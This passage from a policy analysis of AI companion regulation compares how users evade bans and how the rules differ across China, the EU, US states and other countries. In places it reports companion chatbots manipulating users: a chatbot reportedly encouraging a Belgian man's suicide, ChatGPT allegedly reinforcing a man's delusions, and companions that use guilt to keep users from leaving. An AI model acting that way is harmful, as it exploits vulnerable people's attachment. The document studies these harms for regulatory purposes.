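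The researchers also compared Italy with a weighted mix of places that had followed similar trends before the ban. Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, suggest that Italians turned to tools for bypassing the block. But the recovery in output doesn't prove that the programmers had got back to ChatGPT. Rival chatbots such as Claude and Bard were still accessible, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), and some programmers may have gone back to working without a chatbot.

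The study shows how quickly skilled adults can adapt when they need a tool for work. Teenagers who want a companion may be just as motivated, but many know less about bypassing a block. A programmer can also use any chatbot that writes good code, whereas someone attached to a persona may want only that persona.

### Age checks on American pornography sites

The best measurements of where users go concern pornography sites. Since 2023, 25 US states have passed laws requiring these sites to check ages. Pornhub, the largest, blocked everyone in most of those states, while its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open.

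In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users between 2022 and 2024. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had blocked access with devices in states where it hadn't, from 16 weeks before each block to eight weeks after. The company that runs the panel knows where its members live, so using a VPN didn't hide their location.

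| What happened to every 100 hours spent on the 25 most popular sites | Hours |
| --- | --- |
| Stayed on sites that ignored the law | 50 |
| Continued on sites that restricted access, apparently through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

Only 50 of the 100 hours had been spent on sites that restricted access. Of those 50 hours, about 60% continued through VPNs, 20% moved to other sites and 20% stopped. The VPN share is inferred, because the panel recorded which sites people visited but not whether they used a VPN. The panel also missed private browsing windows, which many people presumably use for pornography.

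Nearly all the hours that moved went to XVideos and XNXX. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to obscure sites. If companion users behaved the same way, more of them would go to well-known apps such as Talkie than to a site run by one person, so regulators would do better to start with the big apps that ignore the rules.

The panel included only adults, although the laws were meant to protect minors. The indirect evidence about minors is mixed. People aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But desktop viewing fell more in homes with children than in other homes, possibly because children using the family computer gave up.

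*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) studied the same laws through Google searches in Louisiana and 17 other states. It found that three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for the main one that didn't had risen by 48.1%. These figures don't show how many people switched sites, because the two percentages start from different totals and many people reach a pornography site without searching for it.

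These shares would probably be different for AI companions. Pornography viewers don't need an account or a history with a site, so they can easily switch to another. Companion users who switch apps lose the companion's memory of them, but a VPN may restore their access to the same companion. Attached users are therefore likely to prefer a VPN wherever it works.

A VPN gets around a restriction only if the restriction depends on location. It would have helped someone in Australia after Chub AI blocked the country, but it doesn't help a 15-year-old whom Character.AI has identified as a minor, because that company's ban applies everywhere. That teenager has to pass as an adult, switch to another service or stop using AI companions.

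### Australia's social media ban

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms that break the rule can be fined, but children face no penalty. The rule shows what minors do when a law cuts them off from a service they use every day, though it doesn't cover AI companions.

The official evaluation, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), is part of a study that follows more than 4,000 children and a parent of each for over two years. The first follow-up, in March and April, covered 803 children aged 10 to 15, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*. The share with an account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports a smaller fall, from 85.9% to 81.5%,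 in the share who used a platform with or without an account. Counting accounts would therefore make the rule look more than twice as effective as counting users.

Some activity moved elsewhere, with children reporting more use of messaging services and online games, according to CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*. The share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media also rose, from 23.3% to 33.3%.

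In *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, Holt (2026) reported "no statistically significant change" in children's use of AI chatbots, the result most relevant to companions. This is weak evidence against the fear that lonely teenagers would replace Instagram with an AI companion, because few children had stopped using social media and so needed a substitute. A sample of 803 could also miss a small shift.

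Independent researchers found more evasion among older children. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 about four months after the ban began. Of the 14- and 15-year-olds, 63.8% had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18, who are allowed to. From the gap, the researchers estimated that 27% of the younger group were complying. By June the figure had dropped to 6%, according to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*, and 92% of 14- and 15-year-olds had used a banned platform in the past week. (Two of the original paper's researchers hold shares in a company that makes digital wellness tools, which is worth knowing because the paper suggests alternatives to bans.)

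Boing Boing's *Australia's social media ban not working, study finds* describes a separate survey of 408 adolescents in New South Wales, which also found that more than 85% of under-16s were still using the platforms after three months. The surveys cover different ages and months, so their figures shouldn't match exactly, but each found that most children kept using the platforms.

The reasons teenagers kept using social media under the ban apply only partly to AI companions. Weak age checks would have the same effect on any service. In the survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 64% of the 14- and 15-year-olds had never had an account removed, so they had no block to get round. But 42% of the teenagers who still used social media said it was because their friends did, and those under the ban said that, on average, 68% of their peers would have to stop before they would. A companion is used privately,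 so someone who quits has no group to rejoin, which may make quitting easier. But a companion also won't become less appealing when other people stop using theirs.

### Why VPN figures don't count children

The UK's age checks for pornography began on 25 July 2025, and within days VPN apps topped Apple's British download chart. The chart ranking doesn't show how many children used VPNs to avoid the checks.

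A rise in VPN downloads or use can't show that anyone moved to another AI companion. Download charts don't record age, and adults who don't want to show a pornography site their passport have as much reason to install a VPN as a 14-year-old does. There are also more adults. Some people install a VPN for work or privacy, try several before choosing one, or download one and never turn it on. Even regular use doesn't reveal which sites a person visits.

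Search data have the same problems. A Phoenix Center paper uses American searches for "VPN" as a sign that people are trying to get round the pornography laws, and argues that minors are especially adept with VPNs. The searches can't confirm that claim about minors, though it may be true. Google also judges location by internet address, as Brown and colleagues point out, so a search made in Texas through a Canadian VPN connection isn't counted as coming from Texas.

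VPN figures also leave out most of the ways children evade a rule. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked teenagers about workarounds, 57% mentioned lying about their age when a platform asked, 44% giving a false birth date at sign-up, 42% using the account of a parent or older sibling, and 30% using a VPN. Children can also switch from a restricted companion to an app with no age check, which requires none of these workarounds.

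VPN downloads can both overstate and understate how many children evade a rule. Companies' counts of removed accounts aren't much better. Meta said that Australia's ban had affected 1.5 million teenage accounts in its first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, but a child who loses an account can open another.

### China's limits on gaming

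China has restricted how long minors can play online games since 2019. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) tested the first version of the rule in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, using data from Unity, whose software runs many games. The data covered about 2.4 billion player profiles and, according to Shen in the South China Morning Post, 7.04 billion hours of play.

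The researchers counted play as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day on at least six days a week. After the rule began, accounts were 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in a given week. The researchers did not treat this as a meaningful change, because they had decided in advance that only a change of at least twofold would matter in practice.

These data can't show that China's limits failed for minors, although they are often cited as proof of failure. The sample has far more profiles than China has people, so it must include many duplicates and almost certainly a great many adults, whom the rule didn't restrict. The overall figures could therefore hide a large fall among 13-year-olds.

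Surveys of minors, by contrast, found less gaming after China tightened the rule in August 2021 to ban gaming on weekdays and allow one hour a day at weekends. Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* used a nationally representative survey and found that minors' gaming time fell sharply. Their total time online fell too, so they apparently didn't just replace games with other apps. *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also found less gaming, and not only among heavy players.

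Young people may not admit to forbidden gaming in a survey, so the real drop could be smaller than reported. But surveys that identify minors are still better evidence about minors than data from anonymous accounts. The surveys suggest that a strict rule can reduce use without most of it moving elsewhere.

China's companion rules could have a similar effect, because apps can use the same identity system. But children can replace a companion app more easily than a particular game, since any general-purpose chatbot can play a friend if asked. The results apply even less to countries where children can open an account without an official identity number.

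### What attachment changes

Attachment can keep people with a service or lead them to recreate what they lost. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2025, some users campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o to get it back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that people who saw their companion as inseparable from that model didn't think the companion could be moved, so they protested. If a regulator closed a service for good, protest wouldn't help these users, and they would probably be among the most distressed.

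Other attached users go to a lot of trouble to move. Namvarpour and colleagues describe people who copied their chat histories, moved characters between services and built replacement systems because they didn't want a company to decide whether the relationship could continue. Saved memories make moving easier. China requires providers to let users copy their chats, which is kind to users but also helps them move, since they can load the same file into an app with no crisis protocol.

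Casual users have less to lose and may already use another app. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 170 people who used AI chat assistants, the median respondent used three assistants and only 17.6% used just one. The survey covered assistants rather than companions, but someone who chats to a persona twice a week could probably switch apps easily.

The people who move could thus include both those who care least about a particular companion and those who care most. This is a guess, but it matters because the second group may already be at greater risk. Running a model locally takes effort, so for now it will probably attract mainly the second group. Cristina López G, a former analyst of harmful chatbots, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that some users are forming communities to teach each other to build chatbots without safeguards. The guides they write make it easier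 for others to do the same.

### When does a rule reduce harm?

A rule can do good overall even if a few users move to something worse, as long as everyone else gets a safer service. A simple test is to compare the harm to the users who move with the benefit to those who stay.

Suppose that after a rule takes effect, a share *c* of users stay on the service that complies with it, a share *q* quit and a share *m* move to something the rule doesn't reach. The three shares add up to 1. Each group has its own rate of harm, *h_c*, *h_q* and *h_m*, over the same period, such as a year. If the rate before the rule was *h_0*, the rule reduces harm when:

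*c·h_c + q·h_q + m·h_m < h_0*

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real rates for AI companions. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 users came to serious harm each year before a rule took effect. Under the rule, the rate falls to 5 for users who stay with the safer service and rises to 15 for those who move elsewhere, and nobody stops using companions. If 20% of users move, the overall rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15, or 7 per 1,000. If 50% move, the rate is back to 10, so the rule reduces harm only if fewer than half of users move.

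Whether a restriction reduces harm depends on how dangerous the alternatives are. If users went to a general-purpose chatbot with decent protections and a harm rate of 7, the rule would reduce harm even if every one of them moved. The small sites that recruited Character.AI's users look more dangerous than that. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that many only asked users to tick a box to prove their age. Noé Campo, who runs one called Seewa AI, could read every conversation, although the site told users that their chats were encrypted. He had also automated emails to people who stopped replying, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

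### Adding people who quit

People who quit can make the rule look better or worse, because they no longer face the companion's risks but may be hurt by losing it. The next table uses the same invented rates of 10, 5 and 15 and assumes that a fifth of users quit.

| Harm among those who quit, per 1,000 | The rule helps if fewer than this share of all users move |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% |
| 5 | 50% |
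| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 20% |
| 30 | Never helps |

In the last row, the harm to people who quit cancels out the whole benefit to people who stay, even if nobody moves.

Users of companions other than Replika and Doubao have also shown such distress. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) listed 30 occasions on which a provider changed or ended people's companions, half of them for safety or regulatory reasons. For 19 of these, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after, using unrelated forums to account for general trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes.

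The study measures what people write, not what happens to them, and two weeks is too short to show whether they recover. The sample probably also overrepresents upsetting changes because, apart from complete closures, the researchers included most events only if there was a record of users reacting badly. It would be wrong to put the results directly into the table. If the distress usually fades within a month, the harm over a full year might be small.

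Do and colleagues also found that several kinds of distress rose more when the provider gave users no practical help with the change, such as a way to export their chats. Providers offered none in 22 of the 30 cases. Regulators could require such help without weakening the restriction. In the test's terms, this might lower *h_q*, but it might also increase *m* if people used their exported chats to rebuild the companion somewhere less safe.

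People who move may also be distressed by losing their original companion. If that loss added 3 per 1,000 to their rate and nobody quit, the rule would stop helping once about 38% of users moved, rather than 50%.

### What the averages hide

The test leaves out people who use a VPN to stay on the old service, whose rate of harm doesn't change. Suppose companion users split like the hours on the restricted pornography sites, with 60% using a VPN, 20% moving elsewhere and 20% quitting, and that nobody gets a safer version because the provider has blocked the whole territory. The new rate is 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.2 × *h_q*, which is below the old rate of 10 only if harm among those who quit is below 5. A block that most people get around can do little good, and modest distress among those who quit is enough to make it harmful overall.

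In the example, all users are also equally at risk. Suppose instead that a tenth of them are deeply attached and have a rate of 46 per 1,000, while the rest have a rate of 6, so the average is still 10. If only the attached tenth move, and staying still halves a person's risk while moving raises it by half, the rate rises to 69 for those who move and falls to 3 for those who stay. The overall rate falls only from 10 to 9.6, even though 90% of users stayed. It would have fallen to 6 if the same share had moved but all users had been equally at risk.

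A regulator who knows that 10% of users left also needs to know whether those users had been chatting for five minutes a week or five hours a day. Providers have this information for the period before a rule takes effect, and a regulator could require them to report it.

The balance may also improve with time, because children who are too young for a companion today have no persona to lose or saved chats to move. If a rule stops some of them from starting, they avoid the companion's risks without the distress of a shutdown. Studies that follow only existing users won't measure this benefit, which could be larger than the effect on people who were already attached.

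## The regimes compared

The main regimes differ most in whether they protect adults and in whether they restrict the relationship itself or only harmful content. The rows for California and New York include their 2026 laws, which take effect in 2027.

| Regime | Services covered | Ages protected | Age assurance | Dependence and manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Services offering sustained emotional interaction | All, with extra rules for under-18s and under-14s | Providers must collect ages and identify minors | Bans inducing dependence and manipulation at any age |
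| EU, in force | AI systems, online platforms and anyone handling personal data | All, with some extra rules for minors | No general duty for companions | Bans manipulation if significant harm is likely |
| EU, proposed | Companions and general-purpose chatbots; consumer services | Minors, and vulnerable adults under consumer law | Needed before lifting the protections for minors | Would restrict relationships likely to make minors dependent |
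| California | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | Mainly under-18s | Check ages or protect everyone as a minor | Requires reasonable measures against encouraging minors' reliance |
| New York | Nearly all conversational AI | Mainly under-18s | Needed before offering the banned features | Bans twelve features for minors |
| Australia | Chatbots that could produce restricted material; a new duty of care covers chatbots generally | Mainly under-18s; everyone under the new duty | Required for high-risk chatbots | The new duty probably covers intimacy that makes a child dependent |
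| UK | Chatbots that work like social media, search or pornography sites | Mainly under-18s; everyone for illegal content | Required for pornography | Not addressed directly |

The regimes also differ in what a provider must do before launch and what happens if it breaks the rules.

| Regime | Checks before launch | Main remedies | Foreign providers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Safety assessment filed with the regulator; app stores check it | Orders to fix or stop the service; small fines | Not mentioned, but other AI rules allow blocking |
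| EU, in force | None specific to companions | Fines linked to turnover; orders to stop using data | Covered if they serve people in the EU |
| EU, proposed | Provider's own risk assessment | Existing authorities' powers | Covered, with added duties for app stores |
| California | Provider's own risk assessment; audits from 2029 | Penalties per child; lawsuits by families | Covered if they have users in the state |
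| New York | None | Penalties per violation; court orders; destruction of data and algorithms | Covered if the user is in the state |
| Australia | Written risk assessment | Fines of up to A$49.5 million under the codes; lawsuits under the new duty | Covered; a court can order them to leave |
| UK | Assessments of children's access and risks, for covered services | Fines of up to 10% of revenue | Covered; courts can cut off payments and access |

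### Brazil, South Korea and Japan

Brazil relies on child safety law. Its Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent took effect in March 2026 and covers any digital service that minors in Brazil are likely to use, wherever the provider is based. If a service's content is unsuitable for minors, the provider must check users' ages without relying on their word. By default, providers must limit features that artificially prolong a minor's use, such as notifications and rewards for time spent. This rule could apply to a companion that pleads with a child to stay, although the law doesn't mention simulated affection. Foreign providers need a legal representative in Brazil, and fines can reach 50 million reais (roughly $10 million) per violation.

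South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026. Providers must tell users when a service runs on generative AI, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year. The country's privacy law has had more effect on companions so far. In 2021 the data protection regulator fined Scatter Lab, the developer of the companion Lee Luda, about 103 million won. The company had trained the chatbot on people's private messages without proper consent, and had collected data from children under 14 without asking their parents.

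Japan relies mostly on voluntary measures. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but sets no penalties. Its guidelines for AI businesses aren't binding either. Privacy and consumer laws still apply, but a provider could offer a 14-year-old a virtual boyfriend without breaking the AI Promotion Act. The biggest protection for Japanese teenagers so far may be Character.AI's worldwide ban on open-ended chat for minors, which followed lawsuits in the US.

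### Two views of the user

China restricts how companions treat adults as well as minors, whereas California and New York mostly leave adults to decide for themselves. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026), a comparison from Fudan University in Shanghai, traces this to different ideas about the user. Xin calls the American approach "procedural defence". It treats AI as a neutral tool and users as rational people who can decide how close to get to a chatbot, and the law intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. China's approach, which Xin calls "active regulation", treats users as vulnerable and as members of families and communities. It therefore makes providers responsible for designing companions that don't damage family and community ties.

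The history of California's SB 243 gives Xin some support. The original bill would have required providers to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals, a technique that slot machines also use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there wasn't enough evidence of addiction to justify government intervention, and legislators removed the clause. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits after industry groups opposed it.

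Xin compared China's December 2025 draft with the two states' 2025 laws, but both sides have since changed their rules. California's Adam's Law brings back audits and restricts chatbots that encourage minors to rely on them. China dropped its requirement for a human to take over suicidal conversations and, as Xin notes, a parent's right to have a child's chats deleted. The contrast is now much weaker for minors, though it still holds for adults. Xin compares legal texts rather than results, and acknowledges that the effectiveness of both approaches is untested.

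### The case for protecting adults

Just Security argues that the United States should regulate emotional dependence at all ages, ideally through federal law. A companion can harm people by making them dependent, even if it never mentions self-harm and always admits to being a machine. Loneliness also affects older people, and a national survey found that a third of Americans aged 50 to 80 had felt lonely in the past year. In China, one forecast put 18- to 24-year-olds at about 65% of the companion market in 2027, so rules for minors alone would miss most users there.

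Adults have also been seriously harmed. Xin describes a Belgian man in his thirties who killed himself in 2023 after talking to a chatbot on the Chai app for six weeks. The chatbot reportedly encouraged him and told him his children were dead. Dong and Wang cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself. These cases are good reasons to protect adults, but not necessarily to regulate dependence, because a narrower rule against encouraging suicide or delusions would also address them.

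The main objection is that adults are entitled to choose their own relationships, including ones others consider unhealthy. This has some force, because Just Security itself cites research finding that even brief chatbot conversations can ease loneliness, especially among the most isolated older people. A regulator that treated heavy use as proof of harm might take companions away from the people who benefit most.

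Autonomy is a weaker objection to rules against manipulation. When De Freitas and colleagues tested manipulative replies to users' goodbyes, many of the adults who kept chatting were repeating that they wanted to leave. China requires a companion to stop when the user asks, which helps such users do what they have already chosen.

Dong and Wang would go much further. They would require providers to assess a user's risk with a questionnaire and other checks before unlocking highly immersive features such as a customised romantic partner, much as brokers check whether an investment suits a client. Users with mental health problems or intellectual disabilities would have to name a contact, and the provider could offer these users emotional companionship only if the contact consented. This requirement would be a barrier to the service, although the researchers say the contact shouldn't act as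 one. An adult with depression might have to ask a sister for permission to use a companion chatbot, and the provider would learn about a condition the user may not have told anyone about.

Their proposal does address a gap in laws that define vulnerability by age. Dong and Wang point to Vietnam's AI law, which also protects disabled people and those without legal capacity from AI that exploits their weaknesses. A ban on exploitation restricts the provider, so users don't have to prove they are well enough to chat.

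### Vague standards

Even supporters of regulating dependence struggle to define it. Just Security acknowledges that what is harmless comfort for one person can be dependency for another, and that regulators will find it hard to separate companionship from entertainment, support and addiction.

Dong and Wang suggest four signs that a service offers an emotional relationship:

- it interacts with the same user repeatedly
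- it adapts its replies to that user's history or preferences
- it goes beyond a task to offer comfort or company
- its main purpose is to build or strengthen something like a human relationship

A service wouldn't need to show all four, so providers would still have to guess how many are enough. A general-purpose chatbot with memory already meets the first two. Vagueness causes practical problems, as when Doubao and Qwen closed even agents that only did tasks.

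A list of banned tactics, like New York's, is easier to check than China's ban on inducing dependence, but New York's list is so broad that it includes personal opinions. A short list that covered making it hard to leave, inducing guilt and discouraging contact with other people would mostly avoid both problems. It could also apply to adults without restricting ordinary warmth. Providers would eventually find tactics that aren't on the list, so regulators would need the power to add more. New York's attorney general already has a version of that power.

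### What regulators check, and when

The UK's law and Australia's industry codes mainly control content, which officials can test for more quickly than dependence. California and New York try to regulate users' relationships with companions by restricting specific outputs and features, such as claims to feel emotion. Officials can test for these quickly too, but a lonely teenager could still end up talking only to a companion that avoids all of them.

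China does the most to vet AI companions before launch. Besides the safety assessment, separate rules from March 2026 require expert review of certain high-risk AI activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, according to Latham & Watkins. The companion rules also encourage providers to test products in a government-backed "sandbox", a controlled setting for new technology. These requirements fall just short of a licensing system. In City-Yuwa's translation, the Measures require a provider to file its assessment but don't say that the regulator must approve it before launch. Provincial officials review the reports every year and can order a new assessment or inspect the company. App stores come closest to being gatekeepers, since they must check the filings and can refuse apps that break the rules.

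New York relies on enforcement after the fact, but its attorney general needn't wait for a child to be hurt, because the New York State Senate's text of S9051B allows a lawsuit against anyone who "is about to engage in" a violation. California combines providers' self-assessment with liability. A state law in force since January 2026 also bars companies from escaping liability by arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, as EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* explains.

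Just Security describes drawbacks to both approaches. Liability may come only after someone has been hurt, while checks before launch can push companies into abrupt decisions that hurt existing users. Liability also works badly against a company with no money, as Character.AI's bankruptcy suggests. Checks before launch depend on providers assessing their own products honestly.

### Why providers respond differently

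Companies have responded to restrictions in four main ways.

| Response | Examples | What probably made it attractive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local version | MiniMax's Xingye in China and Talkie abroad; Chai's subscription requirement in Australia | The market is worth keeping, and the provider can separate its users by country |
| Worldwide change | Character.AI's end to open-ended chat for minors | The legal risk was large, and age mattered more than location |
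| Withdrawal | Chub AI from Australia; personas from Doubao and Qwen | The market or feature earned too little to justify the cost of complying |
| Non-compliance | Pornography sites that ignored American age-check laws; sexualised characters on Miaowu Xiaoshouji | Enforcement looked unlikely or slow, and compliant rivals gave up customers |

There are only a few cases of each response, and companies rarely explain their reasons fully. Non-compliance is the hardest response to see because developers of small apps don't announce that they are ignoring a law.

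A market's revenue seems to matter more than the maximum fine when a provider decides whether to stay. Italy supplied a minimal share of Replika's users, but Luka still worked to meet the conditions for returning there, perhaps because they were modest. Clear duties that are cheap to meet give a provider reason to stay, while uncertain ones make leaving the easier choice, especially for a small company. The American Innovators Network opposed an earlier version of Adam's Law, arguing that it would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to the California State Assembly.

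A local office gives regulators more control but doesn't guarantee compliance. ByteDance and Alibaba, both headquartered in China, went further than the Measures required. Alien Chat's developers were also in China but launched without the required registration.

The wording of a rule can also encourage companies to make local versions of a product. Geopolitechs noted that China's draft didn't cover products aimed at overseas users, which left companies free to sell a different companion abroad. A company has more reason to change its product everywhere when a lawsuit over a child's death could threaten the whole business.

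New York requires courts to hold related companies jointly responsible, as far as the law allows, if they arranged their structure to avoid liability and this would prevent the state from recovering what it is owed. This could help if a provider transferred its companion to a new company during an investigation, but the state would still have to find someone with assets it could reach.

### Can one product comply everywhere?

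Jones and Wirz, in *AI chatbot regulatory developments*, compare the laws on chatbots to a Matryoshka doll, except that all the layers apply at once. A companion law doesn't replace the privacy, consumer and online safety laws around it. Even so, a provider could meet many of the rules with one product that:

- reminds users every hour that it is an AI and can't feel human emotions
- ends the chat as soon as the user asks
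- refers users in crisis to help
- checks ages without relying on users' word
- gives minors no romance, sexual content, flattery or memory of personal matters, and at most two hours a day

Following the strictest rule on every point doesn't always work. New York bars a chatbot from using a minor's personal matters from an earlier session, but California's Adam's Law, according to CalMatters's text, requires parental controls that can adjust each default, including the one that turns memory off. A provider that permanently disabled memory to satisfy New York might breach California's law, unless it could argue that a chatbot with no memory feature has no setting to adjust.

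A provider that admits only verified adults would avoid most of these conflicts, which makes excluding minors attractive even where no law requires it. Its duties would still conflict in three areas.

New York requires providers to offer an age check that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous. An anonymous check wouldn't satisfy a Chinese rule that required a real name, so a company might need a different method in each place.

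New York requires providers to delete age-check information immediately unless New York or federal law requires otherwise. California's Adam's Law requires providers that admit minors to keep the documents auditors need for as long as the chatbot is in use, plus five years. A provider can't keep a New Yorker's face scan to comply with the Californian law, so it would have to show auditors its test results and error rates instead of the original checks.

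**Retention of chats.** Adam's Law requires providers to keep records of a child's self-harm for at least three years, and they can't delete the child's account while they are keeping those records. China's Measures let users delete their chat history. They also require providers to keep logs in line with other laws, but don't make clear whether this includes deleted conversations. The GDPR gives people in the EU a right to erasure. Its exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or national law, so California's duty to keep records wouldn't qualify.

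The provider could reduce the conflict by storing safety records where the chatbot can't read them. That would preserve evidence for California without letting the chatbot bring up a past crisis with a user in New York. Separate storage wouldn't satisfy a valid deletion request from someone in Dublin, so the provider should apply the three-year rule only to users the rule covers.

**Notice to guardians.** China requires providers to contact a guardian or emergency contact in a suicidal crisis, even if the user is an adult. Under Adam's Law, a provider can connect a child to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent, and need not send an alert that would put the child at risk of serious harm. China's Measures require providers to protect users' privacy, but have no express exception for cases where the guardian is a danger to the child.

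A provider that applied China's rule to adults everywhere could breach the GDPR in Europe. Telling a man's sister that he is suicidal discloses information about his health, which the regulation generally allows in an emergency only if he has explicitly consented or is incapable of consenting. The provider could ask for consent when he signs up, but he could refuse, or withdraw it later. It would therefore need to know which country a user was in before deciding whom to contact, and a VPN could make the user appear to be in a different country.
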